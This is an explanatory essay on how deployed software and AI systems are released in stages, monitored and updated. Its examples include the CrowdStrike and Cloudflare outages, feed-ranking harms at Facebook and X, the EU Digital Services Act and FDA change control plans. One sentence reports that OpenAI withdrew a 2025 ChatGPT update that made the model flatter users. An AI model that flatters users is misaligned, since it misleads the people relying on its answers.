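CrowdStrike sent out two kinds of update. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), it released new versions of the program itself in stages, first to its own employees, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The other kind, Rapid Response Content, specified which patterns of behaviour the program should look for. CrowdStrike treated this as configuration data and did not stage it. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2024), CrowdStrike's senior vice president Adam Meyers said the company released 10 to 12 of these updates a day, each to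 all customers in one session.

The fault dated from February 2024, when a new version of Falcon added a template for detecting attacks on the channels that Windows programs use to communicate. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) found that the template's definition listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. The mismatch caused no trouble as long as the entry for the 21st input was a wildcard, which matches any value, because the program then never tried to read the missing input. All 12 automated test cases and the first four updates that used the template had a wildcard there.

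On 19 July, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released two more updates, one of which had a specific pattern for the twenty-first input. The company's checking software approved that update because the software was also written for 21 inputs. On customers' computers, Falcon tried to read that input, which did not exist, and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had affected about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services, including airlines and hospitals. Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but staff still had to repair the ones that had crashed, at first by hand. CrowdStrike introduced an automated method on 22 July. By 29 July, the number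 of Windows computers online with Falcon was about 99 per cent of what it had been before the update.

A staged release would almost certainly have prevented this. Computers crashed the next time Windows notified Falcon of communication between programs, so a trial on a few of CrowdStrike's own computers would probably have revealed the problem within minutes. CrowdStrike now tests every content update, releases it one ring at a time, collects data from each ring before moving to the next, and rolls the update back if problems appear. Customers can choose to receive updates early, later or not at all. The company also added a check that stops the program from reading an input that isn't there, so the same mistake would no longer crash a computer even if it got through every ring.

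However, the February version of Falcon contained the fault when it went through CrowdStrike's staged rollout. Nothing went wrong then because no update yet used the twenty-first input. CrowdStrike lists the success of the earlier updates among its reasons for releasing the July one, but those updates all had a wildcard in the last position, so their success was evidence only about updates of that kind.

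Even a very short first stage would have caught the July fault. The argument for sending such updates to everyone immediately is that attackers move quickly, and Meyers told the hearing that customers who delay an update go without the latest information about threats. This is a good reason to keep the stages short, but a weak one for skipping them.

In *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), Microsoft now requires security companies in its partner programme to release security updates gradually and monitor the results. In CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*, Microsoft's David Weston says that companies that cannot meet the requirements cannot be partners.

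### Changes that skip the stages

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made a similar mistake in 2025. On 5 December its engineers were gradually releasing a change to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability when they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the change. They turned the tool off with a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling faulty rules, but nobody had used it on that type of rule before. This second change went through a separate configuration system that reached every server within seconds, and it exposed a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the failure lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28 per cent of its web traffic.

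Another configuration change had caused an outage of about two hours and ten minutes on 18 November (Cloudflare, 2025). That change was a new data file for a machine-learning system that detects automated traffic. After the November outage, Cloudflare decided to release such changes in stages, but it had not finished the work by December.

*Code Orange* reports that Cloudflare completed this work in 2026 and now releases most configuration changes gradually, with monitoring and automatic rollback. If a server cannot read a new file, it keeps using the old one. The same lesson applies to machine-learning systems, because a new data file can change their behaviour as much as new code can.

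### What staging assumes

A stage without failures is good evidence only if a failure would have appeared during it. Xu and colleagues advise staying at the 50 per cent stage for at least a week, because a one-day test gives too much weight to heavy users. People may also react strongly to a new design at first and then get used to it. Harms that build up over months, or that affect a whole community, need much longer studies.

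The early users must also resemble the later ones. Microsoft's employees do similar work in similar ways, and people who volunteer to test new features tend to be unusually active. In 2017 Microsoft tried a new default view in the Android version of Word that made documents easier to edit on a phone. Most volunteers who sent comments said they liked it. But in the experiment, engagement rose only among the about 30 per cent of people who edited or created documents, and it fell among those who only read them. Microsoft redesigned the feature so that a document opened in the new view by default only if the user had last closed it in that view.

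A random sample of ordinary users avoids this bias but puts them at risk sooner. Cloudflare instead releases each change to free customers first in part of its network, and more slowly to the most critical services. This limits the damage from a bad change, but a fault in a feature that only paying customers use would not appear until later.

Comparing two groups also works only if users in one group don't affect users in the other. Suppose a social network changes its ranking so that people post more insults. Their friends on the old version will see those insults too, so both groups have a worse experience and the measured difference understates the harm. Some failures also appear only when enough people have the change. A new service might run well for 5 per cent of users but fail under the load from all of them, which is why LinkedIn sometimes adds a stage at 75 per cent.

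Staging works best when engineers can undo the change. Netflix can put users back on the old version of its app. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025 after it made the model flatter users, although small-scale tests with users had looked favourable. Rollback stops further harm, but it cannot recover leaked private data or reverse an injury. When a change could cause harms like these, engineers have to make the first stage safe by other means, such as putting a safety driver in a self-driving car.

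## How do recommender platforms find harms that short experiments miss?

Recommender platforms look for slow harms by surveying users, keeping some people on an old version for months, and paying attention to publishers' complaints. Outside researchers and regulators look for harms that the companies have missed or left unaddressed. These methods work fairly well when a change affects only the person who receives it, but much worse when a new ranking changes what people post.

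### Why a harmful change can pass

Nobody can directly measure whether a post was good for the person who saw it, so engineers rank posts by a proxy metric, something measurable that they expect to rise and fall with the outcome they want. The usual proxy is engagement, such as clicks, likes, comments and viewing time. In April 2023, for example, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

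Milli and colleagues tested how well this proxy matched what users said they wanted. They collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm had chosen, and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order. The tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets ordinarily vary), and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm had chosen. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, so the algorithm would have passed an experiment judged by time spent.

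Changing the proxy can cause a different problem. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by users' own ratings, angry and hostile tweets became rarer, but users may have seen more tweets that agreed with their politics.

A short experiment can also end before users tire of a feed or form a habit. Creators take time to adapt as well, and a small experiment gives them almost no reason to. A newspaper gains little by starting more arguments when only 1 per cent of users have a ranking that rewards them, but it may gain a lot once everyone has that ranking.

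### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would change its News Feed to encourage "meaningful social interactions" among friends and family. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used internal documents to describe the point system that followed. It gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, message or reshare. These weights were the same for affectionate and insulting comments. Facebook then adjusted the points for how closely the people were connected. Before that adjustment, a post with 20 significant comments scored 600 points, more than a post with 500 likes.

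Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook and to get more out of it. The company was also worried because comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017. In tests in August 2018, time spent fell as predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. The change had worked by those measures, but when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had got worse.

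Publishers and politicians were adapting too. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that autumn that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50 to 80 per cent. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Facebook's data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshares made angry voices more prominent.

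This is good evidence that some parties changed what they posted, since they had little reason to accuse themselves. It is harder to judge how much worse this made public debate. BuzzFeed had lost 13 per cent of its traffic in the first half of 2018, so it had an interest in blaming the algorithm. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43 per cent rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but that rise came in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence, which would have angered people under any ranking.

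Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, many of which had been growing for decades before the company existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that any algorithm risks promoting some harmful content and that Facebook had a team to reduce it. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) responded to the newspaper's whole series, accusing the paper of quoting selectively and arguing that Facebook turned down some of its researchers' ideas because the disadvantages outweighed the benefits.

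Facebook corrected part of the problem in spring 2020. For posts about politics and health, it weakened a component of the algorithm that promoted posts likely to draw comments and shares as they passed from user to user. Early tests had shown that this reduced false content. When a manager proposed extending the change, she recorded that Zuckerberg would not launch it if it meant a "material tradeoff" with the interaction metric, which had caused the problem. In August 2021 the company announced wider tests of giving less weight to likely comments and shares on political posts.

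### A fault that came and went

Facebook also ranks some posts lower on purpose, including those from accounts that repeatedly spread misinformation. In October 2021 its engineers noticed a surge in views of such posts. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), based on a leaked internal report, reports that the engineers could not find the cause. The surge subsided after a few weeks and then returned several times until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022.

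During those months, views of posts from repeat offenders rose by up to 30 per cent worldwide. Facebook's systems also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The internal report estimated that the fault exposed up to half of all News Feed views to possible risks, though that does not mean half of those views were of harmful posts.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, confirmed the fault and said that internal metrics had shown small, temporary increases on five occasions, with no meaningful long-term effect. This is compatible with the 30 per cent figure. If posts from repeat offenders made up one view in a thousand, a 30 per cent increase would raise their share of all views by only 0.03 percentage points, which an engineer watching the average feed would barely notice.

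The fault dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect for about two years, so a staged rollout would probably have missed it, just as CrowdStrike's staged rollout missed the fault in its February 2024 software. Monitoring found the surge, but engineers took about five months to trace it to a cause.

### Holdouts and ad blindness

A holdout is a group of users kept on the old version to measure long-run effects. In *The consumer welfare effects of online ads*, Collis describes one at Facebook whose members receive none of the changes the company is testing, so that staff can measure the combined effect of many changes over time. A holdout can reveal harms too small to detect one at a time. Suppose an experiment can detect only slowdowns of half a per cent or more. Twenty changes that each slowed the feed by 0.4 per cent could all pass, but together they would slow it by about 8 per cent.

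Google used a more elaborate version of the same idea to study ad blindness. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied whether showing people more ads, or worse ones, teaches them to ignore ads. Giving one group extra ads for three months and counting clicks would not isolate this learning, because seeing different ads changes the group's clicks from the first day. This immediate effect also varies with the season and with other updates, often by more than the slow learning effect. The team found it practically impossible to correct for this variation with a statistical model.

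They solved the problem by comparing people who were seeing the same ads but had seen different ones in the past. One way is to put both groups back on the usual ads when the experiment ends. If the group that had extra ads still clicks less, its members have learned to ignore ads. This gives no result until the end, so the team added a comparison that runs every day:

1. One group sees the extra ads throughout the experiment.
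2. Each day, engineers pick a new random group from people who normally see the usual ads, and show them the extra ads for that day only.
3. They compare how often the two groups click.

Suppose the newly chosen group clicks on 100 ads and a long-exposed group of the same size clicks on 95. Both groups see the same ads on the same day, so the long-exposed users have become 5 per cent less willing to click.

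Hohnhold and colleagues found that this willingness changed quickly at first and then levelled off, approximately following an exponential curve. If L is the final size of the change and k is the speed of learning, the change after t days is about

L(1 − e^(−kt)).

If half of the remaining change happens every 30 days, a two-week experiment captures only about 28 per cent of the total change, and a three-month study about 88 per cent.

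Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years because of research by Hohnhold and colleagues on ad blindness, which is users' learned tendency to ignore ads. They report that the cut was good for both users and the business, although short experiments can make showing more ads look more profitable. This is strong evidence that a long study can reverse the conclusion of a short one. But ad blindness also costs Google money, so the company had a commercial reason to look for it and act on it. Companies have less reason to look for or act on harms that increase their profits.

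The method also has technical limits. The researchers identified people by browser cookies, so they could follow only those who kept the same cookie for months. They checked whether this biased the results and found that ad quality predicted changes in people's behaviour, which a fault in the cookies would not explain. Each study took about three months and produced one data point for their models. They also acknowledge that an experiment on users cannot measure how advertisers or publishers react.

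For this last reason, an ordinary holdout would have underestimated the harm from Facebook's 2018 change. A person kept on the old ranking would still have seen posts from parties that had turned negative to suit the new ranking. Facebook could have changed the ranking in only some countries, but it would then have had only a few countries to compare, each with its own elections and crises.

### Experiments from outside

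Outside researchers cannot change a platform's algorithm, but they can ask volunteers to install a browser extension that reorders the feed before it appears. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X (formerly Twitter) in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), the final version of which appeared in *Science* in 2025. Affective polarization means hostility towards people who support the other party. The researchers used a language model to check political posts for eight attitudes, such as partisan hostility and support for political violence, and to mark posts that expressed at least four.

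The experiment ran during the 2024 election campaign with 1,256 Americans. After three days with an unchanged feed, some participants saw 91 per cent fewer of the marked posts for a week, and others saw 23 per cent more. On a scale from 0 to 100 degrees, those who saw fewer felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did (95 per cent confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). The researchers found no significant effect on how much people used X or engaged with posts.

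The two groups moved in opposite directions, which makes it more likely that the posts caused the change. But both intervals come close to zero, and a week is too short to show whether the effect lasts.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. They compared the normal feeds with five alternatives, which promoted constructive posts, added reliable news or replaced some political content. Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between how people felt about their own party and the other party by 1.5 points out of 100. The estimated effects of all five were in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant on their own. Time spent fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit and rose slightly on X.

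Participants who saw the new rankings also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence. A company that tracked only polarization would have counted the change as a success and missed the worse experiences.

The extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because creators would then have a reason to post more constructively. This is plausible because creators responded to Facebook's incentives in 2018, but no experiment on individual users can confirm it.

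Other experiments have found no political effect. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. They engaged less with the platforms, but their political attitudes and polarization did not measurably change. Related experiments that removed reshared posts, or showed people fewer sources they agreed with, also found no effect on polarization. The reshare result is evidence against the view of Facebook's data scientists, at least about readers' attitudes, but it leaves open whether reshares changed what parties chose to post.

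*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for some of these null results. In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became somewhat more conservative on current issues. For example, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues Republicans consider important. People who switched the other way showed no comparable change. Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarization.

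X's algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after it was turned off. If the same thing happens on other platforms, researchers can learn little about an algorithm's earlier effects by turning it off after people have used it for years. Users may also keep their new habits after a company reverses a harmful ranking change. However, the result for switching the algorithm on comes from only 1,206 people, all of whom had been using the chronological feed rather than X's default, so they may respond differently from most users.

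### What the Digital Services Act adds

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to look for such harms whether or not doing so is profitable. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that at least a tenth of the EU's population uses each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In August 2026 the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to this group, classing ChatGPT as a search engine.

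Under Article 34, these companies must assess at least once a year how their services, including their algorithms, could cause systemic risks such as harm to children, elections or mental health. They must also do this before releasing any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. An independent auditor, paid by the company, checks compliance every year. Approved researchers can apply through a national regulator for internal data. Detailed rules in force since October 2025 list the results of a platform's own experiments among the data they may request. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

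An assessment before release might have helped in 2018 by making Facebook consider how publishers would respond to the new points. It would not have helped with the 2021 fault, which nobody had planned.

The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. It has also fined the marketplace AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products (Scott and Jahangir, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, 2026). In July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026), the Commission objected to infinite scrolling, autoplay and personalised recommendations on Instagram and Facebook.

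On 6 November the European Commission turned to TikTok's "rabbit holes", in which the feed responds to a person's interest in a subject by showing more and more of it. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* gives sadness, isolation and body image as examples of subjects where this can do harm. The finding is preliminary, and TikTok disputes it.

Audits have had less visible effect. In 2026, FTI Consulting, which Pornhub pays to audit it, rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub still refuses to check ages across the whole site, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites.

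Critics object that companies define and grade their own risks. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how TikTok did this in its 2025 report. TikTok grouped repeated exposure to similar videos with overuse, social comparison and dangerous challenges, and rated the category as a whole. It rated the risk medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them.

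TikTok's main safeguard is a model that breaks up runs of videos that are harmless individually but may be harmful in large numbers. TikTok does not disclose how much repetition it allows. To support the lower rating, the company cited how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the safeguard deals with videos that do not break the rules, so the number of removals is not evidence that the safeguard works. A direct test would measure how often, and for how long, users still receive runs of videos on the same troubling subject.

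There is a case for letting companies make the first assessment, because they have the data and understand their systems best. The Commission can then challenge that assessment, as it did with TikTok, but the process can be slow. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a preliminary finding that Meta had poorly assessed the risk of scam advertisements. That risk had remained largely unchanged through the company's first four annual reports.

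Shared standards leave companies less room to choose their own tests. The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and Scott and Jahangir found that most companies compared their practices with the guidelines in 2026. Snapchat added two risks to its assessment: children under 13 getting access and criminals recruiting minors. For rabbit holes, a similar standard could define a harmful run of videos and require every platform to report how often its users receive one.

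## How is an approved system monitored and changed without a new approval?

A social media company can change its ranking without permission, but an American maker of medical devices generally needs permission for any change that could significantly affect safety. Test results are evidence about the version that engineers tested, so if a company retrains software that reads chest X-rays, some of the old evidence may no longer apply. But if the company never changes the software, it can't correct mistakes or adapt to new scanners. Requiring a new application for every update would keep the evidence current but delay repairs.

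The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, offers a compromise called a predetermined change control plan. The company submits the plan with the device, listing the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. The agency proposed the idea in 2019, and a law passed in December 2022 gave it explicit authority to approve such plans.

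### What a change control plan contains

According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan should describe the changes, provide a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their impact. The current edition, issued in August 2025, keeps the same three parts.

The description should list a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. Typical examples are retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving results for a group of patients the device already covers. The company also has to explain how often it expects to update the device, whether software or staff will make the changes, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

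The protocol covers the data, the retraining, the tests and the release of the update. The company chooses the measures and pass marks in advance, and keeps the test data away from the people developing the model. This separation matters more when a company tests many versions. Suppose a retrained model that is no better than the old one has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the company tries ten such models, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. The FDA therefore asks companies that reuse test data how they will stop developers from learning too much about the data.

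The company should compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. Otherwise small losses could add up unnoticed. Recommender platforms use holdouts to address the same problem.

In the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, explains how the changes affect one another, and considers their combined effect. If a new version fails its test, the company must record the failure and leave the old version in place. It can repeat the test only if it finds that the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan.

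A plan cannot cover changes to the device's intended use, or most changes to the conditions or patients it is approved for. A company also needs a new submission to change the plan. Departing from an authorised plan can make the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can have it seized. The guidance is not binding, so a company may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

### A permitted retraining and a forbidden one

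In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, intensive care software reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. Under the plan, the retrained version must significantly reduce the false alarm rate and keep sensitivity, the share of unstable patients it detects, within a set margin of the original device's.

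The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original model detects 90 per cent of unstable patients and the margin is two percentage points. The retrained model has far fewer false alarms and detects 89.5 per cent. If the company tested each version on 4,000 separate cases of instability, it can be 95 per cent confident that sensitivity has fallen by no more than about 1.6 points. That is within the margin, so the company can release the update after revising the labelling and telling users. With only 1,000 cases for each version, the same detection rates could only rule out a fall of more than about 2.7 points, and the update would fail.

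In the FDA's other version of the story, the retrained model can predict instability before it begins. The company wants to advertise this, but it needs a new submission because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. A doctor might also respond differently to a prediction than to an alarm about a patient who is already unstable.

Even a change on the list can need a new submission. In another example, a company planned to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings, but had to judge the results against a reference standard other than the one in its protocol. The FDA would no longer know whether meeting the agreed pass mark showed the same level of performance.

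These limits make a change control plan most useful for improvements that a company can foresee. An unexpected fault may need a repair that the plan doesn't list, and the company may then have to apply for approval while the faulty device is still in use. Returning to an earlier version can help if an update introduced the fault, and the guidance includes a question about whether the company has criteria for doing so. It doesn't help if the fault was in the original device.

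The FDA will also consider plans in which the device retrains itself automatically, and suggests limiting how far it may change. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, are wary of continual learning. When a model keeps changing, it is hard to tell which version made a mistake, and the model may adjust to random fluctuations and become less accurate without anyone noticing. The model also needs a steady supply of correct diagnoses to learn from, which hospitals often can't provide quickly.

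### What to measure, and when

After release, the company needs to know whether the device still works as well as it did in testing. NASA's limiter on the F-15 could disconnect a faulty controller in a fraction of a second, but a team monitoring a medical device may have to compare months of records. Dolin and colleagues treat this monitoring as a set of statistical tests on data from before and after release.

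Input drift, a change in the patients or measurements that the software receives, is the easiest thing to check. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* gives the example of a hospital replacing its MRI scanner with one that has a stronger magnet. The new images may look different enough to make the software less accurate. Engineers can detect the difference immediately because they don't need to know any patient's diagnosis.

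Input drift doesn't always make performance worse. A hospital might start treating older patients, and the software might work just as well for them. Performance can also fall while the inputs stay the same. If doctors adopt a treatment that prevents a common complication, the same blood pressure readings will be followed by fewer complications, and software trained on old records will overestimate the risk. The monitoring team can't detect this by comparing readings alone, so it also needs to know what happened to the patients.

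That information can arrive late or never. Staff may learn within hours whether an intensive care patient became unstable, but a cancer that software missed on a scan might not cause symptoms for a year or more, and another hospital might then diagnose it. Researchers sometimes use a quicker substitute, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90, but it may become less reliable if hospitals change when they readmit people. Treatment can also make a correct warning look like a false alarm in the record, because a nurse may act on the warning and the patient may stay well.

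Once they have outcomes, engineers can test whether performance has fallen too far from its original level or below a fixed minimum. Suppose a device had 94 per cent sensitivity in testing, the largest acceptable fall is five points and the minimum is 85 per cent. At 88 per cent, it has fallen too far but is still above the minimum. By running both tests, the company would learn that something has changed before the device becomes unacceptable.

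### Where to set the alarm

Results vary by chance from month to month, so engineers have to decide how bad a month must be before they investigate. Suppose 200 patients in a group of hospitals become unstable each month and the software normally detects 90 per cent of them. It misses 20 in an average month. A fault then lowers its sensitivity to 85 per cent, so that it misses 30. If each month's results are independent, the choice of threshold has these effects:

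| Missed patients in a month that trigger an investigation | False alarms while the software works normally | Average time to detect the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 25 or more | One every 7 months | 1.2 months |
| 28 or more | One every 23 months | 1.5 months |
| 31 or more | One every 9 years | 2.2 months |
| 34 or more | One every 54 years | 4.2 months |

A threshold of 34 almost eliminates false alarms, but the fault continues for an average of 2.7 months longer than with a threshold of 28. Since the fault causes ten extra misses a month, that is about 27 more missed patients. False alarms take staff time to investigate, and staff may stop taking alarms seriously if there are too many. For a device that monitors for life-threatening problems, a false alarm every two years is probably worth accepting.

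A good average can hide a serious failure in a smaller group. Suppose a tenth of the unstable patients are children, and the software's sensitivity for them falls from 90 to 70 per cent. It then misses six children in an average month instead of two, but total misses rise only from 20 to 24, which would usually stay below a threshold of 28. Dolin and colleagues therefore recommend looking for changes in which patients the software gets wrong, as well as in its overall score.

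Checking every group separately causes more false alarms. If engineers run 20 independent monitors, each with a 4.3 per cent chance of a false alarm in a month, at least one will go off in 59 per cent of months. As with repeated checks during a rollout, correcting for this makes each monitor less sensitive. Customising a device for each hospital also makes faults harder to detect, because each version has data from fewer patients.

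### How much monitoring happens?

Only 9 per cent of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release, according to an October 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues that Dolin and colleagues cite. The review was about gaps in reporting, so some companies may have monitored their devices without saying so in public documents. The figure also predates the FDA's 2025 draft guidance, which *From Bench to Bedside* quotes as advising manufacturers to have a plan for monitoring performance. Even so, 9 per cent is low for products whose performance can change when a hospital buys a new scanner.

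The FDA collects reports of malfunctions and injuries in a public database, MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined its reports on AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023 and found that many entries were missing, vague or misleading. The database also does not record whether a model's training data resembled the patients it is now used on, and a mismatch between the two is one of the main sources of risk. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers devices cleared up to July 2023, found adverse event reports for 5.2 per cent of them and recalls for 5.8 per cent. Both rates were lower than for other devices cleared by the same route. AI devices may cause fewer injuries, but doctors may also fail to notice when software has contributed to a wrong diagnosis.

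Accuracy is only part of what matters to a patient. A 2026 analysis reported in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* found that researchers had tested only three of more than 1,300 authorised AI devices for whether they improved patients' health. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* notes that statistical monitoring also tends to neglect the people who use the software. For example, busy nurses could gradually stop checking a model's advice while its error rate stays the same.

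Generative AI, which produces text or images, will make surveillance harder because a company may build its device on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company develops and can change. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on regulating such devices, and Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* reports that manufacturers may need to monitor the foundation model as well as their own. Otherwise, the supplier might change how the device behaves even if the manufacturer follows its own change control plan.

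Users also ask different questions as they gain experience with a model, according to Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*. The team, most of whom work at Google, doubts that complaints and serious incidents alone can reveal enough, and warns that hospitals and developers often keep their data in separate systems. The FDA has not yet settled its approach. The agency's paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and in it the agency asks 26 questions, according to Lenz (2026) in *Regulating a Moving Target*. By November the agency had received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

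Other countries may adopt change control plans too. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, which RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* describes as a guide for agencies writing their own rules.

### Safety cases that change with the evidence

When a monitoring alarm shows that a measurement has changed, engineers still have to work out whether the system is safe to use. Denney, Pai and Habli proposed a way to connect monitoring data to that judgement in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015). A safety case usually rests on assumptions made before release. In a dynamic safety case, engineers identify the most uncertain assumptions, monitor data that bear on them, analyse whether the safety argument still holds and respond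 if it doesn't.

A safety case for a delivery robot might assume that its camera fails no more than once in 1,000 hours. If the robots' records show one failure in 200 hours, a rule written in advance could require every claim that depends on the camera to be marked as doubtful and reviewed by an engineer. The operator might keep the robots off busy streets until the review is finished.

*Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues, 2017) makes the related proposal that people and the system itself should keep producing evidence throughout the system's life, particularly if the system changes its own settings. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates a version of this on a simulated underwater vehicle. When a sensor slowed down, the vehicle's software used a mathematical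 model to find a new combination of speed and sensors that met the requirements, then added the result to the assurance case. If it couldn't find one in time, the vehicle had to stop.

The result is only as reliable as the model. If the model leaves out strong currents, the software may prove that a setting is safe when it isn't. Dynamic safety cases have a similar weakness, because they can track only assumptions that somebody wrote down and found a way to measure. Engineers also can't use them to learn quickly about very rare accidents, because the 3/p rule applies to live data too.

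Published examples of both ideas are mostly prototypes and simulations, but industry uses parts of them, such as the continuing checks on assumptions that UL 4600 requires for autonomous vehicles. Letting software revise the safety argument by itself is difficult because someone independent still has to judge whether the revision is sound. Using live data to alert engineers is easier to justify, and would improve on a safety case that nobody reads after approval.

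### Software updates for cars

Carmakers can send new software to thousands of vehicles overnight, which raises the same conflict between fast repairs and evidence about a particular version. In countries that apply the United Nations' Regulation 156, including EU members, a manufacturer needs a certified process for managing updates. Before each update, it must assess whether the change affects anything regulators checked when they approved the vehicle type. The manufacturer must get the approval extended before releasing an update that changes the brakes' approved performance, but normally doesn't need to for a new music app.

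The regulation also covers the risks of installing an update. A car must have enough power to finish the installation, and if the installation fails, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. Manufacturers must record which software affects each approval so that inspectors can check what a car is running.

Under UN Regulation 156, regulators certify the manufacturer's process for sorting and delivering updates, and significant changes go back to them. With an FDA plan, regulators can instead authorise particular significant changes in advance, along with the tests each must pass. The FDA approach gives a company more freedom over changes it can predict, while the UN approach is better suited to frequent minor updates that nobody could list beforehand.

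The United States gives carmakers the most freedom. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and the road safety regulator, NHTSA, does not approve updates before release. An update can therefore repair a dangerous fault within days, or introduce one just as quickly. If an update corrects a safety defect, the company must still report it as a recall, even if the update is installed remotely. NHTSA can then check whether the repair worked, which matters because some recalls have failed to fix the fault.

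## When do incident reports lead to a repair?

Before a company can repair a fault in a system already in use, somebody has to notice it and tell the people who can fix it. In American aviation, pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to an agency that cannot punish them. NHTSA, the road safety regulator, requires companies that run automated cars to report crashes. Both kinds of report can lead to repairs. But when Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in 2025, NHTSA opened its investigation because of a news story, and a year later it was still asking whether the repair had worked.

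### Confidential reports in aviation

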